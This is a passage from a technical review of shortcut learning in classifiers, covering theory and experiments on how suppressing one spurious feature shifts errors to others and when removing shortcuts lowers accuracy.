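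With labels for one shortcut, both methods nearly closed the gap for that shortcut but at least doubled the gap for the other. With labels for both, they reduced all the gaps. However, subsampling's accuracy on the training mix fell sharply, to 71.1%, because the smallest groups contain only about ten pictures each.

The last column gives accuracy on pictures where both cues were wrong. Unlike accuracy in the other two columns, it improved whichever shortcut the method had labels for. The same was true of the two other methods that Li and colleagues tested in this way. Accuracy rose on the hardest pictures while it fell on some of the easier ones.

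Methods that guess the shortcut labels have the same problem. They usually take their guesses from a briefly trained network, assuming it has learned only the shortcut. But the network learned the two UrbanCars shortcuts at different times. After one pass through the data, its answers matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6% of the time. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. EIIL, one such method, had a background gap of 4.2 points and an object gap of 24.7 points when it used guesses from the first pass. With guesses from the second pass, the background gap was 21.5 points and the object gap was 6.8.

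ImageNet also contains a natural example. Many of its training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, typically the name of a carton factory. When the researchers added a similar watermark to every picture in the validation set, a ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Training the final layer on pictures with altered textures reduced the network's reliance on texture but increased the watermark's boost to carton accuracy from 30 points to 36. Altering the backgrounds had the same side effect. The six-point increase is weak evidence because the validation set has 50 pictures per class, so it represents only three cartons. The watermark's effect on accuracy across all classes barely changed.

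Their remedy trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered picture, and a classifier that sets how much weight each layer gets. On UrbanCars it reduced the three gaps to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, but the designer must know what both shortcuts are. They left explaining the effect to future work.

### Why the errors move

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, worked out an explanation for linear classifiers. The label *y* is +1 or −1, and both values are equally common. The input is a list of numbers, one for each feature:

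x = (a·Z₀·y, b₁·Z₁·y, …, bₖ·Zₖ·y)

The first number is the intended feature and the others are shortcuts. The constants a and bⱼ set how large each feature is. Each Z is +1 when its feature points to the right label and −1 when it points to the wrong one. The intended feature is right with probability p, shortcut *j* is right with probability ρⱼ, and all the features err independently.

Suppose someone trains a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on unlimited data of this kind. It will learn weights that cancel out the sizes of the features, so that each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount of evidence. Alavi calls this amount the feature's salience. It is the log-odds that the feature is right:

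s = ln(p / (1 − p)) for the intended feature, and sⱼ = ln(ρⱼ / (1 − ρⱼ)) for shortcut *j*

A feature that is right half the time has a salience of ln 1 = 0. One way to suppress a shortcut is therefore to set its value by coin toss in every training example. A shortcut treated this way is *covered*, and the classifier gives it no weight.

Now take the inputs on which the intended feature points the right way, and group them by which shortcuts mislead. The classifier's margin on a group is

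M = s + (saliences of uncovered shortcuts that point the right way) − (saliences of uncovered shortcuts that mislead)

It gets the whole group right if M is above zero and the whole group wrong otherwise.

Suppose the bird in a picture points to the right label 90% of the time, the background 95% of the time and a photographer's watermark 80% of the time. Their saliences are 2.20, 2.94 and 1.39. The table gives each group's margin, calculated before rounding.

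| Shortcuts covered | Neither misleads | Only watermark misleads | Only background misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.53 | 3.76 | 0.64 | −2.13 |
| Watermark | 5.14 | 5.14 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Background | 3.58 | 0.81 | 3.58 | 0.81 |
| Both | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |

Without suppression, the classifier fails only when both shortcuts mislead. If the designer covers the watermark, the classifier also fails when only the background misleads, because the bird and the watermark together outweighed the background (2.20 + 1.39 against 2.94), but the bird alone does not. In general, covering a shortcut makes the classifier fail on a group it used to get right if the shortcut pointed to the correct class there and the group's margin was no larger than the shortcut's salience.

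Covering the background instead lets the model classify every group correctly. The margin falls from 3.76 to 0.81 when only the watermark misleads, but that is still enough for a correct classification.

In this example, the classifier doesn't rely more heavily on the background after the designer covers the watermark. The background's salience is 2.94 before and after, but there is less evidence to set against it. Tests that measure reliance by how often a classifier's answers agree with a shortcut can therefore show an increase even when the shortcut's salience hasn't changed. On inputs where all three features vary at random, the answers would agree with the background 75% of the time before the watermark is covered and 100% of the time afterwards. Some of BERT's apparent switching to hidden shortcuts may have been of this kind, if the test examples also contained the targeted shortcut.

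The same rule holds for training data without noise, where gradient descent moves towards the widest-margin boundary. Every uncovered feature is then perfectly reliable in training, and its salience is the square of its size. An intended feature of size 1 and shortcuts of size 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 therefore have saliences of 1, 0.81, 0.64 and 0.49. When the two smaller shortcuts mislead, the classifier is right at first, because 1 + 0.81 is more than 0.64 + 0.49 = 1.13. Once the designer covers the largest shortcut, the classifier is wrong, because 1 is less than 1.13. In Hermann and colleagues' terms, logistic regression on noisy data weights features by their predictivity, and the widest-margin classifier weights them by their availability. Trained networks respond to both, so neither formula should predict their behaviour exactly.

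### How many shortcuts have to go

The hardest group is the one where every uncovered shortcut misleads. The classifier's margin on this group is the salience of the intended feature minus the saliences of all the uncovered shortcuts. Covering another shortcut removes one of the subtracted terms, so the margin can only rise. That would explain why accuracy on the hardest UrbanCars pictures improved whichever shortcut the methods suppressed.

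If the hardest group has a positive margin, all the others do too. The classifier therefore gets every group right exactly when

s > Σ sⱼ, summed over the uncovered shortcuts

The designer only has to cover enough shortcuts that the intended feature outweighs the remaining ones combined. Covering the most salient shortcuts first takes the fewest edits.

The condition is easier to see with odds, which are multiplied, than with log-odds, which are added. A bird that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, and a shortcut that is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1. The bird therefore outweighs one such shortcut but not two, whose combined odds are 16 to 1. With four of them, the designer would have to cover three. If each were right only 60% of the time, their combined odds would be about 5 to 1, and the designer could leave all four uncovered. The number of shortcuts matters less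 than their combined strength relative to the intended feature.

A designer could also meet the condition by strengthening the intended feature. If the bird predicted the label correctly 99% of the time, its salience would be 4.60, enough to outweigh the example's background and watermark combined (4.33) without any suppression. In the linear model, the data alone determine this salience. In a neural network, it also depends on how well the network has learned to extract the feature, which promotion could improve.

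The theory makes some strong assumptions. "Right" refers only to inputs where the intended feature indicates the correct label, so if the bird does so 90% of the time, a model using only the bird can't be more than 90% accurate. The rule treats shortcuts as independent, although real ones often occur together, as lakes and overcast skies might. It also assumes that the designer edits every training example. When Alavi simulated the model with half the examples edited, covered shortcuts kept some of their weight, and only 35% of the predicted failures happened, compared with 98% when every example was edited.

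### Cats and dogs with four shortcuts, then eight

Simulations of the linear model mostly check the algebra. Alavi ran a harder test of whether deep networks follow the same rule, using small pictures of cats and dogs with four artificial shortcuts: a black or white patch in the corner, a red or blue tint, a green or magenta border, and faint horizontal or vertical stripes. Each shortcut agreed with the label 95% of the time. Alavi trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on each of the 16 possible sets of covered shortcuts, and tested it on all 16 combinations of misleading shortcuts.

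With ordinary training, the network scored 99.2% on pictures like those in the training set and 0.0% on its worst group. Covering more shortcuts barely helped until the last one:

| Shortcuts covered | Worst-group accuracy (average over sets of that size) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% |
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 6.3% |
| 4 | 70.9% |

The sufficiency condition predicts this pattern. A network that can use only the animal classifies about 73% of these small pictures correctly, which corresponds to a salience of about 1.0. Each shortcut has a salience of 2.94, so any one of them outweighs the animal. The best result from removing only some of the shortcuts was a worst-group accuracy of 22.1%, which came from removing all but the tint, a shortcut that networks used less than the patch or the border.

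The network also lost accuracy where the rule predicted a loss. When Alavi covered a shortcut that pointed to the correct answer but left a misleading one uncovered, accuracy on the group fell by an average of 32.7 points. Across all groups and sets, 97.6% of statistically significant changes were in the predicted direction.

Covering a shortcut lowered accuracy by an average of 8.5 points on groups whose misleading shortcuts were already covered, contrary to the prediction that it would make no difference. The model had been using the shortcut to get the right answer for pictures in which the animal was hard to recognise. Accuracy can fall for this reason even when there is only one shortcut.

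The 70.9% result also supports suppression. These networks started from random weights, and the labels were their only training signal about the animal. Once all four shortcuts were useless, they learned to tell cats from dogs about as well as their architecture allowed on this data.

Alavi then added four more shortcuts, including a coloured stripe and a small checkerboard, and covered only the original four. In groups where at least one new shortcut was misleading and none of the old ones were, average accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.3%. Accuracy fell significantly in 11 of these 15 groups and improved in none. The other four groups each had only one misleading shortcut, which the other three new ones could still outweigh. Worst-group accuracy was 0.0% before and after.

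So a designer who knew about half of the shortcuts would have gained nothing in the worst case and lost a lot in others. After learning to ignore four shortcuts, the network showed no sign of relying less on the rest. Covering all eight raised worst-group accuracy to 68.6%.

### Birds with a background and a watermark

For a more realistic test, Alavi built a version of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird 95% of the time and a semi-transparent stock-photo watermark matched it 90% of the time. The network was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

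| Shortcuts covered | Only background misleads | Only watermark misleads | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Background | 99.5% | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| Watermark | 86.2% | 99.5% | 85.8% |
| Both | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.2% |

Covering either shortcut lowered accuracy by a few points on pictures where the other was misleading, but it raised worst-group accuracy by 19 or 27 points, depending on which was covered. If the designer could cover only one, the better choice was the background, which the network relied on more. Covering just one shortcut was well worth doing here, unlike in the cat and dog experiments. The bird was a stronger cue than either shortcut, so the network was close to getting every group right before any suppression.

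Unlike the usual four groups in Waterbirds, each of these groups contains both kinds of bird. Because 78.9% of the birds are landbirds, a classifier that always predicted "landbird" would score 78.9% on its worst group. Worst-group scores from the two datasets are therefore not comparable.

The rule predicted the direction of these changes better than their size. By Alavi's measurements, the ordinarily trained network gave the bird more weight than the background and watermark together, so the rule predicts that it would get every group right. It still made errors on individual pictures in which the evidence from the bird was unusually weak. Covering one shortcut also made the network rely more on the other, which did not happen in the logistic model. The watermark's measured salience rose from 2.6 to 3.3 after Alavi covered the background. The increase in errors on these pictures could therefore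 come both from the loss of support and from the network relying somewhat more on the watermark.

Better pretrained networks started with higher accuracy but still had the problem. With ordinary training, worst-group accuracy was 54.7% for a ResNet-18 and 85.4% for the largest network, a CLIP image model that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures. Covering both shortcuts raised it to between 97.1% and 99.4% for every network. A smaller CLIP model also showed the Whac-a-Mole effect. When Alavi covered its watermark shortcut, accuracy on pictures with misleading backgrounds fell from 96.2% to 90.1%.

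Alavi also tried covering all the shortcuts while retraining only the final layer, for both the animals and the birds. Worst-group accuracy reached 95.7% on the birds, close to the 98.2% from retraining the whole network. On the animals with four shortcuts, it reached only 19.0%, against 71.3% for full retraining. Alavi concludes that the network trained from scratch had never learned to represent the animal, whereas the pretrained one already represented the bird and only had to use that representation. The two experiments also differed in task difficulty and shortcut strength, so pretraining may not be the whole reason. But the result on the animals shows that covering every shortcut can fail if training can't change the representation.

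### When an edit changes the intended feature

Editing pictures to counter a shortcut depends on leaving everything else in them unchanged. Suppose an image editor replaces the lake behind a gull but also turns the gull into a sparrow. If the picture keeps its label, the network trains on a sparrow labelled "waterbird". Designers can use an automatic validator to reject such edits, but some will get through.

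In the linear model, a wrong edit reverses the intended feature. If a fraction δ of the edits are wrong, the intended feature agrees with the label in

p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ

of the training examples. For a bird that is right 90% of the time, this is 0.9 − 0.8δ. If the designer has covered the background but not the watermark, the bird has to stay more reliable than the watermark, which is right 80% of the time. So 0.9 − 0.8δ must be above 0.8, which means that fewer than 12.5% of the edits can be wrong. If both shortcuts are covered, the bird only has to be right more than half of the time, and the limit rises to 50%. Covering more shortcuts makes training more tolerant of bad edits, because there is less for the weakened intended feature to compete with.

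Wrong edits can do much more harm when the training data is noise-free. If the uncovered shortcuts are right in every training example, they fit both the wrong edits and the correct ones, while the intended feature fits only the correct ones. Gradient descent can then move towards a classifier that ignores the intended feature. In one simulation, a single wrong edit among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. This extreme result is unlikely on natural data, because a single real example on which the uncovered shortcuts are wrong is enough to give the intended feature some weight again.

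Alavi tested the effect on the birds by pasting in birds of the other kind without changing the labels:

| Share of wrong edits | Worst group, background covered | Worst group, both covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.4% | 98.2% |
| 5% | 63.4% | 96.8% |
| 10% | 45.7% | 85.9% |
| 20% | 16.5% | 78.9% |

With only the background covered, the network learned to rely on the watermark more than the bird, and getting 5% of the edits wrong was enough to undo the whole benefit. With both the background and the watermark covered, the network held up much better, but when 20% of the edits were wrong it classified every image as a landbird, which explains the 78.9% figure.

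Alavi had predicted higher limits than these before the experiment (10% with the background covered and 50% with both). Only 21% of the birds are waterbirds, and correcting for this lowers the predictions to 3% and 21%, which fit the results well. But Alavi worked out the correction after seeing the original predictions fail, so new data would be a better test of it.

Automatic checkers can be very poor at catching wrong edits. In one experiment, Alavi trained a second network to make edits that would change the classifier's answers, and used CLIP to check that the object was still recognisable. CLIP accepted 92% of the edits that had altered the bird. The editing network had in effect learned to make wrong edits that passed the check. CLIP also relied on the background, which made it a questionable test of whether a picture with a new background still showed the same bird.

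### Finding the shortcuts to cover

The theory suggests a procedure, which Alavi calls PEEL (Propose, Edit, Evaluate, Learn). It applies each edit from a list of candidates, such as swapping the background or removing a watermark, to held-out pictures and measures how far the network's score moves compared with harmless edits such as mirroring the picture. For each edit that moves the score significantly more, it samples 50 edited pictures and drops the edit if too many have the wrong label. It then retrains the network on pictures with the remaining edits, and repeats until no new edit has an effect.

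PEEL measures the network's score, which can reveal shortcuts that measuring only the answer would miss. One test for reliance is to change a shortcut and count how often the network's answer changes. With eight shortcuts, that test found nothing in three of five runs, because when one shortcut changed, the others kept the answer the same. At most 1.3% of the answers changed. Measuring the score found all eight shortcuts in every run. A network that relies entirely on shortcuts can therefore appear not to rely on any particular one.

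With exact edits, PEEL raised worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars from 20.0% to 94.1% and brought all three gaps to within about two points of zero, without using group labels. Exact edits are possible on UrbanCars because its pictures are composites whose parts can be swapped. In another version, AI models looked for patterns in the network's mistakes, proposed the shortcuts and edited the pictures. This version's worst-group accuracy was 72.0% on UrbanCars and 78.9% on the bird dataset with two shortcuts.

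The weak point of that version was the editing, which often failed to change a shortcut even after it had been named. The edits almost never damaged the object, but only 14% to 43% of those that passed the checker changed the type of background, depending on the dataset. None of the three editing methods tested could reliably add or remove a watermark. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which gender is a shortcut for hair colour, the method did slightly worse than ordinary training (42.8% against 44.8%).

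Text was harder still. Alavi had a language model rewrite inference problems from MNLI in 12 ways, including changes to word overlap, and trained BERT on the results. BERT's score on HANS rose from 59.0% to at most 64.7%, while product of experts, with a shortcut model designed around the word-overlap cues in HANS, reached 69.8%. Although the edits targeted the right shortcut, the rewriting model hardly ever produced the examples BERT needed, in which the hypothesis reuses only words from the premise but does not follow from it.

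### Which labels can be left out

Zheng and Makar (2022), in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*, reached a related conclusion in a different way. They considered datasets with many extra labels, only some of which mark shortcuts. A hospital might have retinal photographs, each recorded with a diagnosis, the camera used, and the patient's age, sex, income and other illnesses. Balancing the data on every label would be difficult. Two yes-or-no labels and a yes-or-no diagnosis give eight combinations, but twelve such labels and the diagnosis give 8,192, many of which would contain no patients.

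They proved that it is enough to deal with the labels that directly affect the picture. Camera type changes how a retina looks, so a network can use it as a shortcut. A patient's sugar intake may be related to the diagnosis, but if it affects the picture only through the disease, the network has no separate cue. If the designer makes the diagnosis independent of the labels that directly affect the picture, the best possible predictor uses only the part of the picture that reflects the disease. Its expected loss then stays the same however the link between the diagnosis and those labels changes.

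One way to create that independence is to weight each example by

P(label) × P(shortcut value) / P(label and shortcut value together)

In the standard Waterbirds training set, 23.2% of the birds are waterbirds, 74.1% of the backgrounds are land, and 1.17% of the pictures show a waterbird on land. Each of those pictures gets a weight of 0.232 × 0.741 / 0.0117, or about 14.7, while each picture of a landbird on land gets 0.78. After weighting, the background no longer predicts the type of bird.

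Zheng and Makar use two statistical tests to find the relevant labels. They discard a label if it is unrelated to the diagnosis once the other labels are known. They keep a remaining label only if the picture contains information about it that the diagnosis and the other labels don't provide. Pictures have too many pixels for the second test to work well on them directly, so Zheng and Makar first train a network to predict the labels from the picture, then run the test on its predictions.

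The method was tested on bird pictures with twelve labels. Two were for real shortcuts, the background and small black patches that imitated camera faults, and the other ten were irrelevant. The method picked out exactly the two shortcuts in all ten simulations, whereas testing the raw pictures did so in only one. When the links between the shortcuts and the birds were reversed, a classifier that used the selected labels did better than one that used all twelve.

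Their second experiment, on retinal photographs, had only one shortcut, so it didn't test the selection. The improvement was small. Under the reversed link, the method scored 0.72 (standard error 0.026) and ordinary training scored 0.69, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Both papers conclude that a designer needn't remove every potential shortcut. Zheng and Makar remove all the real ones and ignore labels that were never usable as shortcuts. Alavi's condition allows real shortcuts to remain as long as the intended feature outweighs them. This is less work but gives weaker protection, because a remaining shortcut still affects the classifier's score and can decide the answer when the evidence from the intended feature is faint, as the errors on the two-shortcut birds illustrate. Zheng and Makar's guarantee is stronger, but it holds only if the shortcuts are among the recorded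 labels and every relevant combination of label and shortcut appears in the data.

Neither method can work from pictures and labels alone, since these don't determine whether the bird or the background is the intended feature. Alavi proves that a classifier can't do well under both interpretations. When the bird and background disagree, as with a waterbird on land, the right answer under one interpretation is wrong under the other, so a classifier's two accuracies on such inputs add up to 100%.

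The designer must supply the missing information. Zheng and Makar's method uses assumptions about what causes what, and PEEL uses a check that an edit has left the bird unchanged. That check requires a person or a model that can already recognise the bird.

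## Can removing shortcuts make predictions worse?

Removing a shortcut can lower accuracy even when no second shortcut is left to mislead the model. There are three known causes. The intended feature may be noisy, so the shortcut was supplying information the model can't get elsewhere. The removal procedure may damage the intended feature along with the shortcut. Or the model may have too few training examples to learn every feature, so removing one input changes how it fits the others. No training method can overcome the limit that a noisy intended feature puts on accuracy, but a better removal procedure or more data can reduce the other losses.

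### When the shortcut carries real information

Suppose again that the bird in a picture indicates the right label 90% of the time and the background 95% of the time, with independent errors. The best classifier follows the background whenever the two disagree, so its accuracy is 95%. Removing the background therefore lowers accuracy by five percentage points if backgrounds are as reliable as in training, and raises it only if their reliability falls below 90%.

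*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) assumes that a spurious feature adds no information in deployment. Under that assumption, a model loses nothing by ignoring the feature. But real correlations can weaken without vanishing, or stay the same.

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, studied 16 prediction tasks using tabular data on health, employment, education and politics. They sorted the features by whether they cause the outcome. For diabetes, for example, they classed education as a cause and hypertension as an effect. In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were more accurate than models that used only the causes, on both familiar and new populations. The causal models often had far fewer features, such as five out of 7,491 for predicting deaths in hospital.

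Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of the tasks with the largest gaps. The relation to the outcome hardly changed between populations for many non-causal features, but changed a lot for several supposedly causal ones. A symptom, for example, can be a reliable sign of an illness in any population without causing it. The results on the 16 tasks are therefore a good reason not to discard features merely because they are non-causal, but they provide little evidence about features whose relation to the label doesn't hold in new populations.

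Image classifiers can also benefit from shortcuts. In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) asked crowdworkers whether the features a ResNet-50 relied on most were part of the object or only accompanied it. In one picture, most of a matchstick was outside the frame, and the network recognised it by the flame.

For each of 324 classes, they compared the images that the network correctly assigned to the class with those it wrongly assigned. In 84 classes, the wrongly assigned images had stronger spurious features and weaker core features, so the spurious features had probably caused the errors. In 17 classes, the pattern was reversed, with the core features favouring the wrong images and the spurious features helping to correct them. The other 223 classes fitted neither pattern. This evidence is indirect, because they didn't remove the spurious features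 to see which classes got worse.

### When removal damages the intended feature

One way to erase a shortcut from a network's representation is to fit a linear probe for it, then delete the direction the probe uses. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) repeats this until linear probes can no longer find the shortcut. But because the shortcut and the intended feature are correlated, the probe may use both, and deleting its direction can then remove part of the intended feature too. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can use intended features even when the shortcut's own features would make it perfectly accurate. The probe can widen its margin by using the intended features if they help separate the examples nearest the boundary.

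A made-up example shows how removing a shortcut can make a prediction worse. Suppose the representation holds only *b*, the evidence from the bird, and *s*, the evidence from the background, and the background probe weights them equally. Deleting the probe's direction replaces *b* with (*b* − *s*)/2, so a classifier that used only *b* now depends on the background as well. For a waterbird on an obvious lake, with *b* = 1 and *s* = 3, the value the classifier uses changes from 1 to −1, and it labels the bird a landbird.

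Each further round of INLP deletes another direction, and enough rounds can delete everything. In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, INLP removed more of the task's features as the shortcut's correlation with the label grew, until the classifier did no better than chance.

In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) designed a projection that deletes the shortcut's directions but preserves the covariance between the representation and the label. They also proved that if an engineer then refits the last layer without a penalty on its weights, any two projections that delete the same directions lead to the same predictions, so preserving the covariance makes no difference. The new projection can help when the last layer stays fixed or the engineer refits it with a penalty.

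### When a penalty shrinks the wrong weights

Penalties on a model's weights, known as regularisation, can also suppress intended features. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, studied a linear model with three kinds of input. Known concepts (C) are features that the designers know cause the label. The other inputs come from a pretrained network, which mixes unknown concepts (U) with shortcuts (S). Unknown concepts also cause the label, but the designers can't tell them from shortcuts, so the simplest penalties apply to both U and S but not to C.

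Suppose there is one input of each kind, and in training the shortcut is an exact mixture of the other two:

S = δc·C + δu·U

If the true weights on C and U are βc and βu, the model can put a weight *t* on the shortcut, reduce the other two weights by *t*·δc and *t*·δu, and fit the training data just as well. A mild penalty selects the cheapest of these solutions. Reducing the weight on C saves nothing, so the outcome depends on δu:

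| Penalty | What it adds up | Resulting weight on the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | absolute sizes of the weights | 0 if δu is between −1 and 1 |
| L2 | squares of the weights | βu·δu / (1 + δu²) |
| Causal effect | squares, multiplied by λu for U and λs for S | λu·βu·δu / (λs + λu·δu²) |

If the shortcut depends only on the known concept, δu is 0 and all three penalties remove it. If the shortcut is a copy of the unknown concept, L2 splits the weight equally between them, which halves the weight on a real cause. The L1 penalty is the same whichever of the two carries the weight. The causal-effect penalty can still remove the shortcut, but only if the designer has good evidence that the shortcut doesn't affect the label and so makes λs very large. Hong and colleagues state somewhat different conditions because they also penalize the weight on C. For L1, with δc and δu both positive, they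 require δc + δu to be at most 1.

Their simulations fit this account. Every penalty worked when the shortcut was correlated only with known concepts. When it was also correlated with two unknown concepts, L1 moved the weight from those concepts onto the shortcut, because one weight incurred a smaller penalty than two, and L2 spread the weight over all three. Only the causal-effect penalty still worked, and the researchers had identified the shortcut for it by setting the shortcut's effect to 0.001 and every other feature's to 1.

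They also state that L2 can't increase the weight on a shortcut, but their proof limits combinations of weights, not each weight separately. Suppose the label equals the cause U, and the shortcut S has a correlation of 0.9 with U, with both scaled to a variance of 1. Given unlimited data, ordinary regression gives U a weight of 1 and S a weight of 0. An L2 penalty of strength 0.1 lowers the weight on U to 0.725 and raises the weight on S to 0.225.

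Results on real data were mixed. The penalties worked on coloured handwritten digits, where colour was the shortcut. On MNLI, where negation words were the shortcut, penalties strong enough to reduce the shortcut's weight also made predictions worse. In a small neural network, the penalties failed even when the shortcut was correlated only with known concepts.

### Harm without noise or erasure

Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, showed that removal can increase errors even when the intended features determine the answer exactly and the removal leaves them untouched. Their example is a linear regression with three intended features. The target *y* and the shortcut *s* are

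y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃

s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃

The only training example is z = (1, 0, 0), with *s* = 1 and *y* = 2. It gives no information about z₂ or z₃. Of all the weights that fit the example, the model uses those with the smallest sum of squares. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the same weights in linear regression.

Without the shortcut, the solution is a weight of 2 on z₁ and 0 on the other features. With the shortcut, the model can give z₁ and *s* a weight of 1 each, which is cheaper because 1² + 1² is less than 2². Its prediction is then

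z₁ + s = 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃

The shortcut gives the model weights on two features that never varied in its training data. The weight on z₂ is correct, but the weight on z₃ has the wrong sign.

| Test input | Correct answer | With the shortcut | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Consider a test group in which z₂ varies around zero and z₃ is always zero. Removing the shortcut raises the mean squared error from 0 to 4 times the variance of z₂. In a group where only z₃ varies, removal lowers the error from 16 times the variance of z₃ to 4 times. The paper's commentary on the example has these two groups the wrong way round. If both features vary, removal helps when

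Var(z₂) + 2·Cov(z₂, z₃) < 3·Var(z₃)

Using the shortcut in effect adds an assumption about features that the training data don't determine. Whether that assumption is good depends on which of those features vary in the test group. A designer can't judge it from the correlation between the shortcut and the label. Khani and Liang proved that even when the shortcut and the label are independent in both training and test data, removing the shortcut can help or hurt, depending on the intended features.

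They found similar effects in neural networks. In one experiment, they trained small networks to detect lipstick using 1,000 celebrity photographs. One network also received a separate input stating whether the person wore earrings. The last column of the table shows results for a network trained without that input but also using unlabelled photographs.

| Group | Share of data | With earrings input | Without it | Without it, with self-training |
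|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |

Removing the input lowered the overall score by one point, but the group with both lipstick and earrings lost 10.9 points and the group with only earrings gained 25.8. The photographs still showed the earrings, so the experiment tested the effect of removing an input, not of ending all reliance on earrings. In another experiment, on pairs of handwritten digits, the difference between models with and without the shortcut shrank as the training set grew, as expected if the loss came from a shortage of data.

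Self-training recovered most of the lost accuracy on the photographs. The network with the shortcut labelled 50,000 more photographs, and a network without the shortcut learned from both these labels and the original ones. In the linear example, this procedure would give the second model the weights 2, 2 and −2. It would no longer need *s*, but it would repeat the first model's mistakes about z₃. The second photograph network did better than that theory predicts, since it kept nearly all the gains in the two groups where the earrings had misled the first network.

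### Features that are needed but don't settle the answer

Some features are misleading in some examples and necessary in others. In natural language inference, "not" and similar words are a common sign of contradiction, partly because dataset writers often made contradictions by negating the premise. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022) gives the premise "I love dogs". The hypothesis "I don't love dogs" contradicts it, but "I don't love cats" does not. A model that always treats "don't" as a sign of contradiction gets the second case wrong, but a model that can't detect "don't" can't distinguish "I don't love dogs" from "I love dogs".

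Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe spurious features with two probabilities. A feature's probability of necessity for a label is the chance that replacing the feature would change the label. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example without that label would produce the label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so a model should ignore it. Negation and word overlap are often necessary but not sufficient. Changing "not" to "also" ought to change a model's answer, so relying on "not" is a fault only if the model neglects the rest of the sentence.

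In one experiment, researchers used INLP to erase an irrelevant feature and a necessary one from RoBERTa-large's representations. The irrelevant feature was a pair of exclamation marks that they had added mostly to neutral examples, and the necessary one was word overlap. Accuracy hardly changed when they erased the exclamation marks, but erasing word overlap sharply reduced accuracy on pairs with high overlap and no entailment. A network that can't detect overlap also can't represent the combinations of overlap and word order that distinguish "the doctor paid the actor" from "the actor paid the doctor".

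This could also explain why Mendelson and Belinkov found word overlap easier to extract after suppression. Joshi and colleagues measured a compression of 3.5 for word overlap under ordinary training and between 3.6 and 4.2 under three suppression methods. For the exclamation marks, compression fell from 47.6 to 10.2 under subsampling and to 42.9 under product of experts, but rose slightly to 48.5 under the third method.

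Balancing the data didn't fully solve the problem either. When trained only on high-overlap examples with equal numbers of each label, the network still did badly on low-overlap examples, especially those with entailment. These examples require different knowledge, such as the fact that northern Canada is cold. Breaking the link between overlap and the label doesn't supply that knowledge, so the network needs more varied examples or better pretraining.

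A low score on HANS can reflect unfamiliar grammar as well as reliance on word overlap. On high-overlap pairs without entailment, RoBERTa-large scored 56.2% when the pairs came from HANS but 93.6% when they came from MNLI. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors".

The same problem arises in detecting toxic comments, where designers often want a model to ignore words for identity groups. Khani and Liang replaced such words with a neutral token, and average accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. Accuracy rose by 19 points on non-toxic comments containing "gay" but fell by 40 points on toxic ones. Self-training helped little here. Some comments are toxic when they mention one group but not another, so the identity word helps make them toxic. Biased labels also contributed, since annotators had marked statements such as "username is gay" as toxic.

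### When the loss is worth accepting

Those who favor suppressing shortcuts can reply that accuracy on the training distribution was never the goal. A model that loses a few points there may still be the better choice if it will be used on different data. How different the data must be depends on how much the shortcut contributed to the model's accuracy.

A simulation by Machlanski and colleagues makes the trade-off easy to calculate. The target depends on a causal feature *x* and a set of non-causal features *r*:

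y = a·x + k·(b·r) + noise

The full model, which used all the features, was more accurate when *k* stayed at its training value of 1 in the test data, but the causal model, which used only *x*, was more accurate when *k* became −1. If *x* and *r* are independent, and ignoring noise, the absolute error is |(1 − k)(b·r)| for the full model and |k(b·r)| for the causal model. Dropping *r* therefore reduces the error only when *k* falls below one half, meaning that the unstable relationship has lost more than half its strength.

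The lipstick experiment gives a similar threshold. Lipstick and earrings did not match in 32.2% of the data. Removing the earrings input raised accuracy by 7.7 points on those photographs and lowered it by 5.1 points on the rest. Average accuracy would therefore improve if mismatched photographs made up more than 40% of the data, assuming the proportions within the matched and mismatched sets stayed the same. Removal was already worthwhile for a designer concerned with worst-group accuracy, which rose from 33.3% to 59.1%.

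Removing shortcuts can reduce accuracy on the original domain with little or no gain on other domains. In one test in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020), noise replaced the words that human annotators had not marked as reasons for the label. Accuracy fell by about 10% on the original domain and rose by only 1.5% on other domains. In another setting, accuracy fell by 6.2% on the original domain and by 2.3% to 5.5% on the others.

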